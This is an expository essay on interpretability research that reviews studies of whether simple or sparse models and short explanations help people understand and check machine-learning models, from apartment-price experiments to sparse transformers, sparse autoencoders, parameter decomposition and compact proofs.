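In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether a simple, visible model also helps people notice mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. One version started with a fixed figure and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway.

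Some people saw the amounts the model used, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the team presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who had a model first guessed what it would predict for each apartment. They then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. The group that could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, which is good evidence that simplicity helps people predict a model. The group that could see all eight amounts did worst, even compared with people who saw no amounts. The team made this last comparison only after seeing the results, but the second experiment found the same difference.

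Understanding the model better didn't lead people to use it more effectively. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done best by copying its predictions. Yet those who could see the two-feature model followed it no more closely than those given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which few buyers would pay. People who could see the amounts corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people without a model gave better estimates for it than people with a model. The number of features seemed to make little difference to whether people caught the mistakes.

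The second experiment, with 750 people, divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to prices in the rest of the United States, and gave similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model. This time, people who could see the amounts corrected the mistakes as well as the others did.

The team suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, half saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, corrections were again smaller among people who could see the model than among those who could not. With the warning, there was no reliable difference between these two groups.

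Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered a second cause, which is that being good at predicting the model's output may have made it harder to notice that the model was wrong. In the first two experiments, people who understood the two-feature model could work out that it would predict a very high price, and that figure may have stuck in their minds. People who couldn't see the amounts assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference remained in the fourth experiment, in which people no longer had to guess the prediction.

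The experiments were limited to one kind of model, one topic, and members of the public who each earned no more than $2.50. People with the two-feature model could also see that it ignored six of the eight facts they were shown, which may have made it look crude.

The researchers themselves found the visible amounts very useful, because they designed the strange apartments by reading the model and noticing how much it added to the price for each bathroom. They were looking for weaknesses in the whole model, while the participants were pricing one apartment at a time. An auditor's job is much closer to the researchers' task, so the results don't rule out that a readable model would help an auditor, but none of the experiments measured how well auditors do.

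### Believing a simple explanation that is wrong

A preference for simple explanations is dangerous when the simple explanation is false. If two diseases together are three times as likely as a single disease, people with the preference that Lombrozo found will choose the single disease and be wrong three times out of four. They may also find it harder to correct themselves later. In Lombrozo's experiments, people who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation later misremembered the evidence in its favour, overestimating how common its disease was.

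Ease of reading has a similar effect. Endress cites a 1999 study in which people judged statements less likely to be true when the text was hard to read. People would therefore be more likely to believe a system that explained itself in short, clear sentences, whether or not the sentences were correct. If its designers chose between explanations by asking users which was more satisfying, they would favor the one-disease answer even when two diseases were more probable.

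Longer explanations do not reliably help. Other studies that Endress cites found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations of psychological findings made people more satisfied with them. Lage and colleagues report that a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues found that very detailed explanations from a medical decision aid made people trust it more and rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, avoided this overreliance but reduced trust.

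Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model, and warning them when a case is unusual. Their third and fourth experiments give both ideas some support. They also suggest, but did not test, hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. An automatic warning would need a second program to detect unusual cases, and people would then depend on that program to know when to look more closely.

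## Whether a model can be both simple and capable

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, the simpler price model predicted as well as the more complicated one by design, so people lost no accuracy by using it. In other cases, a simple model may predict much worse than a complicated one, and then few people will use it, however easy it is to read.

### Small problems with many good models

When the data fit in a table, with columns such as age, income and test results, a simple model often predicts about as well as a complicated one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr try to explain why in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019). They start from the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that a finite data set usually has many good models and no single best one. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

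For a given class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model with a training error within a chosen margin of the lowest in the class. If the best model gets 10% of training cases wrong and the margin is five percentage points, the set contains every model that gets up to 15% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the volume of this set divided by the volume of the whole class. For a finite class in which every model counts equally, it is the fraction of models that are nearly as good as the best.

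Suppose a class has 100,000 models, and 1,000 of them, or 1%, are nearly as good as the best. Someone picks 526 models at random, before seeing the data, and calls them the simple class. Each pick has a 99% chance of missing the good models, so the probability that all 526 miss is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent. The simple class therefore almost certainly contains a good model, though nobody knows in advance which one. Choosing the member with the lowest training error is fairly safe because the class is small.

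The simple class has to be larger when good models are rarer. The table gives the sizes Semenova and colleagues calculate for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability.

| Rashomon ratio of the 100,000 models | Models needed in the simple class |
|---|---|
| 5% | 104 |
| 2% | 262 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 0.5% | 1,051 |
| 0.1% | 5,156 |

"Simple" means only that the class has few members, and those members can be extremely long, like Shalizi's numbered rules. Readability has to come from the designer, who can choose a small class that people find easy to follow, such as scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. The argument then applies if the scoring systems are scattered among the complicated models much as a random sample would be.

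Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random, so they also prove a theorem with different assumptions. This theorem assumes that every good complicated model has a simple one close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its errors only slightly. Under these assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models. Mathematicians have shown that some simple classes contain a close match for every function in a larger class. For instance, a function with only ten different values can stay within 5 of any function that ranges from 0 to 100. But the theorem's assumptions are hard to check for most of the methods and data sets in use.

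The team therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public data sets, most of which had 15 to 25 features. They trained five standard kinds of model on each. Two of these, a single decision tree and logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), were fairly simple. The more complicated ones included random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, the team sampled 250,000 decision trees at a time, each seven questions deep, and used a margin of five points. On the data sets with the largest ratios, all five kinds of model had training errors within about five points of one another, and their errors on new data were within about five points of their training errors.

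Even these large ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, probably mostly because of the size of the trees. A full tree seven questions deep has 128 endpoints, each with a yes-or-no answer, and random answers would all be right about once in 3 × 10³⁸ tries. At such a ratio, a randomly chosen simple class would need about 5 × 10³⁹ members, as many as there are rules of 132 bits. That is far more than in the table, although a 132-bit rule would still have a useful margin of 0.07 with 10,000 examples under the guarantee for short rules. The experiments show a correlation between large ratios and the success of simple models, which Semenova and colleagues call evidence for their explanation but not proof.

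Five percentage points of accuracy can also be a lot to give up. If a hospital tests 10,000 patients, a model that is five points less accurate makes 500 more mistakes.

Their practical advice doesn't require anyone to measure the ratio. Someone who has trained several standard models and found that they perform similarly has reason to think the Rashomon set is large, and should look for a readable model in it. Finding the best sparse model can take an impractical amount of computation, so it helps to know beforehand that the search is likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues complain that people often try very complicated models first rather than last. Rudin makes the same complaint in a 2019 article with Radin, *Why are we using black box models in AI when we don't need to?*

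Models can also perform similarly because there is little to learn. If the labels were coin tosses, every model would be right half the time on new cases, so a simple model would do as well as a complicated one. Real data are rarely this noisy, but noise can hide the finer patterns that only a complicated model could use. *A path to simpler models starts with noise*, a later paper by Semenova, Rudin and others, examines this connection.

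This evidence doesn't show that the same holds for images or language. Semenova and colleagues warn that trees seven questions deep may poorly represent the full class of models when the data are images. In a medical table, each column means something to a doctor, and a few columns may be enough for a good prediction. A single pixel is almost useless for recognising a dog, so a model first has to build useful features from thousands of pixels. Even a large Rashomon set of networks that can do this might contain no model that a person could understand.

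### When fewer parts help

The advantage of a simple model also depends on what makes it simple. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two meanings of parsimony in science. A model has parsimony by constraints if it can fit only a few patterns of data. The fair coin is more parsimonious in this sense than the coin of unknown bias. A model has parsimony by components if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables.

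Complexity and capability often go together, because an extra variable usually lets a model fit more patterns. But a capable model can have many parts and still be simple in the sense of being tightly constrained. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and electrons, is such a model, and its predictions are extremely precise.

Constraints improve predictions if they are roughly true. Most untested drugs may do nothing, so it makes sense to start by assuming a new one has no effect. Aspirin is known to affect the body in many ways, so assuming it has no side effects would probably make predictions worse. Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complicated models beat ones with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or what will happen to fragile families. But very complicated models have been much more successful at predicting protein shapes,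 and climate scientists improve their forecasts by combining dozens of models.

A false constraint can make a model show patterns that aren't in the data. For example, some simple models of brain activity show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time.

Someone who doesn't know which constraints are true may do better with a very flexible model than with a moderately flexible one, a pattern Belkin and colleagues found. Dubova and colleagues illustrate it with noisy data from a cubic curve. A polynomial of degree 20 fits the noise, but polynomials of degree 3 and 1,000 both predict well. Dubova and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well very flexible models perform in entirely new settings.

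Having few parts matters more for a model's readers. Small decision trees, for example, have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. Yet a model that is easy to read may give a false picture of the world. In one example, the relationship between the price of a LEGO set and the minimum age on its box could be positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model included the number and weight of the pieces. A reader who fully understood the one-variable model could still be wrong about why some sets cost more.

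Dubova and colleagues also suggest learning a complicated model first and then compressing it. In studies they cite, the compressed models were as accurate as the originals, while similar simple models trained directly on the data missed useful structure. Psychologists have similarly fitted a complicated model to about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment, then used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgment. A capable simple model may therefore exist even when a direct search for one fails.

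### Legg's theorem

No simple model can be capable of everything, however. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers infinite sequences of zeros and ones that a program can print. A predictor is a program that reads any beginning of such a sequence and always returns a guess for the next digit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, so that from some point on all its guesses are right. Legg proves that there is a constant c such that any predictor p that learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n satisfies

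K(p) > n − c

where K(p) is the predictor's own Kolmogorov complexity. In other words, a predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

Given any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that defeats it. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so we make the first digit 1. It then guesses 1, so we make the second digit 0. If we continue, we get 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time.

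The same method defeats any predictor, because we can run it and write the opposite of each digit it guesses. A program that prints the resulting sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines that reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n, because the predictor fails on it. The predictor's complexity must then be above n − c.

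The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It also holds if the predictor gives probabilities instead of guesses, because we can always make the next digit the one it considers less likely. The ideal Bayesian method, which applies the 2^−L prior to all programs, is exempt only because no computer can carry it out.

Legg also describes a predictor that almost reaches the limit. It stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print digits forever. To guess the next digit after seeing k digits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then copies the next digit from one of these whose output matches the sequence so far. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 digits, and any two that print different sequences already differ within the first k digits. For n of one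 million, this predictor takes about 1,000,041 bits plus a constant.

A model can be very complex and still use a method that is easy to describe. The predictor that stores the number h is an example. Its complexity is enormous, but its method fits in a few sentences because nearly all its bits go into h. No general method can compute h, since a predictor that could compute it wouldn't need to store it and would be shorter than the theorem allows.

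The theorem also concerns a much broader ability than a particular learned model needs. A weather model only has to predict the weather, not every sequence up to some complexity. Legg shows that even a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a million random digits followed by zeros forever. A simple model may likewise do well in a complicated world if the part it has to predict is regular. Natural sequences aren't chosen to defeat a particular model, but people sometimes choose inputs that do. For example, a spammer with a copy of a spam filter can keep changing a message until it gets through.

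Learning further weakens the connection between a model's capability and its complexity. Legg's predictor can use the whole sequence so far as input to each prediction, so nothing it learns from the data counts towards its length. A short training program can produce a network with billions of weights. If we treat the training program as the predictor, the theorem sets a minimum size for that program but not for the finished network.

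A critic of Ruthenis's plan for a stand-alone world-model cited the theorem as grounds for pessimism, because more capable predictors have to be more complicated. Ruthenis replied that something can have high Kolmogorov complexity without being a mess. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to keep in mind, but people can use it because they look up only what they want.

The predictor that stores h supports this reply, but looking something up is much easier than checking everything. Reading six million articles at five minutes each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. A reader could look up what a well-organised world-model contains about a drug, but could not personally check all of it for serious mistakes. Mathematical proof may not be able to rule out such mistakes either, because Legg also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, some true statements about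 powerful predictors cannot be proved, owing to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### Training a language model with few connections

Legg's theorem leaves open how much less capable a readable language model would have to be. One way to find out is to build one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, with most of the weights forced to zero.

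In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all weights are non-zero, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in so many concepts.

The networks learned to predict the next token, or small piece of text, in Python programs. After each training step, the team kept the weights furthest from zero in every weight table and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand remained. The team also limited the network's activations, the values it computes for a particular input, so that only about a quarter were non-zero at each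 point.

To measure how readable the result was, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the network has to choose between two next tokens. They searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They gave every node (a neuron, or a channel that carries information) an on-off switch, and adjusted the switches to keep both the error and the number of nodes low. A node that is switched off always has its average value from the training data, so it carries no information about the current input. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, roughly the loss from giving the right answer a probability of 86%. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights between its remaining nodes.

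The team compared a sparse and a dense network that predicted Python code about equally well. The sparse network's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. These circuits could do the tasks with the rest of the network switched off. When the team switched off only the circuit, the rest of the network did the task badly.

### Closing a quotation mark

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The network's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps.

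Near the input, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The network then closes the quotation with a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

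Someone who knows this circuit could predict the network's answer to every example of the task. But the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network, and some of its nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in Python code.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The team predicted from this circuit that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. The full network did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. The team could also make the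 sparse network treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

This is some of the best evidence that a readable model helps people find errors. Just as Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team designed their strange apartments by reading the price model, these researchers found a weakness by reading a network and then confirmed it. However, they interpreted only three circuits in detail, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

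Circuit size is also an imperfect measure of readability, because each connection may carry a more complicated signal when there are fewer of them. The team tested this by allowing each node in a circuit only two values. The results were noisy, but sparser networks generally performed worse under this restriction. The networks also include a dense table of how likely each of 2,048 tokens is to follow each of the others. Almost none of its roughly four million entries are zero, but the meaning of each entry is easy to understand. The team added the table so that the sparse weights would not have to store common pairs.

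A small, readable circuit could still misrepresent what the network normally does. Setting the nodes outside the circuit to their averages is a fairly weak test of this. A stricter test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, and checks that the answer stays the same. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that their circuits did much worse on this kind of test, and they accept that the circuits are not fully faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which moves from circuits to single weights, cites a critique titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

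### What sparsity costs

In a network of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both. The larger network has a longer description because each non-zero weight could be in more places. Ten times as many places adds about 3.3 bits per non-zero weight. The more readable network therefore had the longer description, and a prior that counted only bits would have favoured the less readable one.

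The biggest drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to use. Better methods could remove some of this excess. The rest comes from the hardware, because graphics chips are fast at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and a sparse network's nonzero weights are scattered irregularly. Gao and colleagues think that even chips designed for sparse networks could not fully eliminate the difference, and that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible.

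They also had difficulty keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to build sparse networks as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, still list size and the amount of computation required as obstacles. Other researchers have begun to build on the idea at scales practical now. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a controlled test bed for such research, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) aims to extract circuits more efficiently.

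Even if simple models became more efficient, complicated behaviour might need complicated circuits. Gao and colleagues expect these circuits to be extremely large in more capable models, perhaps too large for people to understand without other AI systems. They also accept that some abilities may have no simple description.

### Connecting a sparse network to a dense one

Because sparse networks take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to understand an existing dense network. They trained the sparse network together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two networks at each layer. Training rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded matching the dense network's output when one network ran the early layers and the other ran the rest.

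If the bridges work, someone can find a concept in the sparse network, change it there and translate the change into the dense one. The team tried this on a dense network with four layers. They gave it text that opened a quotation with a double mark, then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of mark as if the mark had been single. Translating this change into the dense network made it much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. In a second test, changing a signal that distinguishes lines of code ending in a colon from other lines also moved the dense network's answer in the expected direction, but less strongly.

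Gao and colleagues picked the signals for both tests by hand, and they call the results preliminary. The tests are evidence that the two networks represent the same information at those points. The dense network could still use that information differently, with many more connections, and the sparse circuit would then be a readable account of a different computation.

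## Whether a complicated model can be given a short explanation

Gao and colleagues' bridges still require training a sparse network. Other researchers look for a short explanation of the dense network itself, much as a commentator explains one of AlphaGo's moves. They need a way to measure an explanation's length and to check whether it agrees with the network.

### Describing what a network computes on one input

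As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every token and layer. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each list has 768 numbers. Because of superposition, a single number in the list often means nothing on its own. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns a dictionary of features, each a fixed pattern across the whole list. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few features at different strengths. One feature might be active only when the text is about birds.

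Researchers usually train an SAE to reproduce the activations accurately with as few active features as possible, in the hope that sparsity will make the features readable. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that this fails when taken too far, and that minimum description length is a better target. They imagine sending the activations to a friend who has the dictionary. For each active feature, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is, so the cost of one input is roughly

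k × (b + log₂ D) bits

where k is the number of active features, b is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has 16,384 features, 20 of which are active on a given input. If each active feature takes 14 bits to identify and eight bits to record its strength, the whole description takes 440 bits. With a dictionary of a million features, 15 active features might be enough. Each would take about 20 bits to identify, so the total would be about 419 bits. But if 16 were needed, the total would be about 447 bits, which is longer than the original description even though it uses four fewer features.

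The friend also needs the dictionary. If each feature is a list of 768 eight-bit numbers, the smaller dictionary takes about 100 million bits and the larger one about 6.1 billion. The larger one saves 21 bits per input, so it makes the total message shorter only after about 290 million inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues largely ignore the dictionary's size, because the sender transmits it only once and its share of the total becomes negligible as the data grow. The size still matters to a reader, who at a minute per feature would need about seven weeks of full-time work to read the smaller dictionary and about eight years to read the larger one.

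For an SAE trained on GPT-2, with 65 of its 25,000 features active, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations at the same precision would take 5,376. At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that exactly one feature was active at a time. The paper says this would take 13,993 bits, but its formula gives only about 2,006. (The larger figure seems to come from multiplying by the seven bits for strength instead of adding them.) Memorising still takes more bits than the SAE, but by much less than the paper suggests, and the SAE's figure makes it look better than it is because it reproduces the activations only approximately. The strongest objection to memorising is the size of the dictionary, which would need about 10⁶⁰² entries.

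### Features that make sense one at a time

Code golf shows that a short description can be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a second requirement, which they call independent additivity. The explanation of several features together should be the sum of their separate explanations. Someone who knows the words "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" can understand "big blue bouncy ball" without learning anything new. If features could change one another's meaning, the reader of a 16,384-feature dictionary would have to consider about 134 million pairs, as well as larger groups.

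An ordinary SAE meets this requirement because it reproduces the activations by adding features together. A more elaborate decoder might need fewer bits but would not meet the requirement. The requirement applies only to the SAE, so the network may still combine the features in complicated ways in its later layers.

Even with additive features, choosing the dictionary with the fewest active features can pick the wrong one. Suppose half of all inputs mention something red, half mention something round, and the two are independent. With one feature for each, an average of one feature is active, and it takes two bits to say which are present. An SAE could add a third feature for "red and round" that replaces the other two when both apply. The average number of active features falls to 0.75, but coding the three features separately takes about 2.4 bits. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the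 extra feature even though it makes the description longer. If red things were nearly always round, the extra feature would save bits and would probably be worth including.

Minimising description length can also favour nested categories. If half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds, an ordinary sparse SAE would learn "bird" and "other animal", which take about 1.62 bits per input to send. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 1.5 bits. This shorter code has more active features on average, so minimising only the number of active features would never produce it.

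The team tested the idea by training SAEs of many sizes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and comparing those that reproduced the images equally well. The largest SAEs, which had the fewest active features, mostly learned whole digits that looked like examples from the data. The smallest learned specks and fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes, which combine to form many different digits.

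Nobody had told the program what a stroke was, so this is some evidence that short descriptions can have sensible parts. But the researchers judged the features by looking at them, and strokes are easy to recognise. They hope description length could replace some of the expensive studies in which people rate features. The experiments by Lage and colleagues suggest caution, because new concepts slowed their readers much more than extra lines did.

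### Splitting up the weights

An SAE describes the results of a network's computation, but not how the weights produce them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applies minimum description length to the weights. Suppose a network has learned that the sky is blue. It may store this fact across many neurons in several layers, using weights that also help to store other facts. The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long list and looks for other lists of the same length that add up to it. Ideally, one of these lists would contain the fact about the sky, and removing it would change only the network's answers about the sky.

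APD is designed to use as few parts as possible on any one input and to keep each part simple. It measures simplicity mainly by rank. A table of 768 by 768 weights contains about 590,000 numbers. A table of rank one is a column of 768 numbers multiplied by a row of 768, so 1,536 numbers are enough to specify it. A part counts as simpler if it has lower rank and occupies fewer layers.

For each input, the program estimates how much each part affects the output, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It adds up only the highest-scoring parts and runs the network with the resulting weights. It then adjusts the parts so that the output matches the original network's, the parts together still add up to the original weights, and each part stays simple.

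The team tried APD on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first compresses its inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, then reconstructs them. The second computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads functions like these over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors.

Using the method on larger networks would take a great deal of memory, because each part is as big as the whole network and a thousand parts need about a thousand times the memory. The user also has to guess how many parts an input needs, and only a narrow range of settings worked even on the toy networks.

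*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced these difficulties by making each piece a rank-one fragment of a single weight table. The method learns to predict how much of each piece it can remove on a given input, removes random amounts of the unneeded pieces, and checks that the output stays the same. It recovered the mechanisms in APD's toy networks and in two harder ones, although someone still has to group the pieces that belong together. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another variant, which reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

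### A small language model in ten thousand pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the next version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The method is called adversarial because an optimisation program tries to break each explanation. The program chooses how much of each supposedly unneeded piece to remove, so as to damage the output as much as possible.

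Testing a decomposition requires an opponent that can leave supposedly unneeded parts switched on, because otherwise a fake decomposition could pass. For each training text, someone could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output and mark it as the only part needed. Every text would then have a perfect one-part explanation, but a reader would learn nothing about the network. The opponent exposes the fake by leaving some of the other parts switched on, which spoils the output. In a real decomposition, parts that the network isn't using can be left on or removed with little effect.

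The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many are easy to label, such as one that responds to the word "it" and another that responds to line breaks. When the team made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, used most of the extra capacity they were given. This is good evidence that the pieces reflect something in the network and don't simply multiply to fill the dictionary.

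However, the decomposition is not a shorter description of the network. Each of the 10,000 pieces takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so together they contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million in the weight tables they came from. The decomposition does shorten the account of a single token, since naming 205 of the 10,000 pieces takes about 2,700 bits.

That account is also incomplete. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71, and with every piece switched on it was 2.72. With only the pieces marked as needed, it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for marking a piece as needed. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training computation. This may still be good by current standards, because replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features raised the loss to a level matching 10% of GPT-4's training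 computation.

Robustness is a bigger problem. After 20 steps of searching, the opponent could change the output by a moderate amount, 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps, it could change the output by 40 on the same measure, so pieces that the method marks as unneeded can still have a very large effect in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they reply that requiring it for every possible combination may be too strict, because an opponent can add up tiny amounts of noise that would never matter in practice.

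The team also used the pieces to edit the model. They changed one piece that helps complete emoticons so that it favoured an "o" after a colon, and the edit worked as intended. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The team admits they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also questions the kind of description it shortens, because a list of the weights in use doesn't specify what the network computes with them. Its diagrams of how pieces influence one another can't produce an answer without the original model. The goal is a short description of the computation, and the paper considers its present measure only a proxy for that. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that such descriptions are possible in general, because transformers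 don't seem very sparse. But the commenter would not be surprised if small transformers had complete, readable explanations, since the reality they model may be sparse.

### Three measures that can disagree

Bit count, the number of active features and rank all measure an explanation's simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, sort these measures into three kinds. Parsimony is the number of things the explanation mentions. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to send it to someone with a given background. Complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They warn that the three measures can rank explanations differently, as an invented example shows.

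Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of a million inputs. One explanation is a table of all the answers, and another is a set of forty rules that imply them. Suppose also that a 500-bit program generates the table.

| Measure | Table of answers | Forty rules |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 table | 40 rules |
| Conciseness | 1,000,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Complexity | 500 bits | 2,500 bits |

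The table does better on two of the three measures, though hardly anyone would prefer to read it. It does better on parsimony only because we count it as one entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is often unclear what counts as a single entity, and that parsimony treats a very complicated entity the same as a very simple one. The table's low complexity depends on a program that the reader doesn't have and might never find.

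Conciseness comes closest to what a reader needs if, like conditional complexity, it measures only the information the reader doesn't already have. But two concise explanations can still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid. Neither simplicity nor plausibility was enough to determine which was right.

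### Proving something with the explanation

One way to settle the question is to see what each explanation lets us prove about the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers they had trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right on an average of 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

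The team found that each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Adding one to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 12, 40, 41 and 7, the network therefore gives 41 about 77% of its attention and 40 nearly all the rest, so its answer is 41.

Each proof starts with a theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. A computer then performs the calculation on a particular set of weights. The team measured the length of a proof by the number of operations in this second step. The longest proof runs the network on every input.

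Understanding the network makes shorter proofs possible. Some parts of it, such as those that respond to the order of the numbers, barely matter. The team also showed that the network must be right about an input if it is right about certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, which reduces the work by a factor of about four million. To shorten the proof further, they replaced tables of weights with simpler approximations and assumed the worst case for whatever the approximations left out.

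| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use approximations as well | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column counts the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour once we accept the explanation, which roughly measures how much the explanation leaves unexplained. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained but gave weaker guarantees. If an approximation fitted one network better than another, the same kind of proof usually gave a stronger guarantee for the first network. An explanation that is short because it oversimplifies therefore gives a weaker guarantee.

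This makes proofs a good way to grade explanations, because a plausible explanation gets no credit unless it helps to prove a limit on the network's errors. So far, proofs are less impressive as a way to establish that a network is reliable. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong. Someone who tested a typical network on 10,000 random inputs would find about eight mistakes, and could conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy was above about 99.86%. The proof removes the one-in-twenty chance that the test was misleading. Both figures, like the guarantee for short rules, apply only to inputs from the stated source.

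### Noise without an explanation

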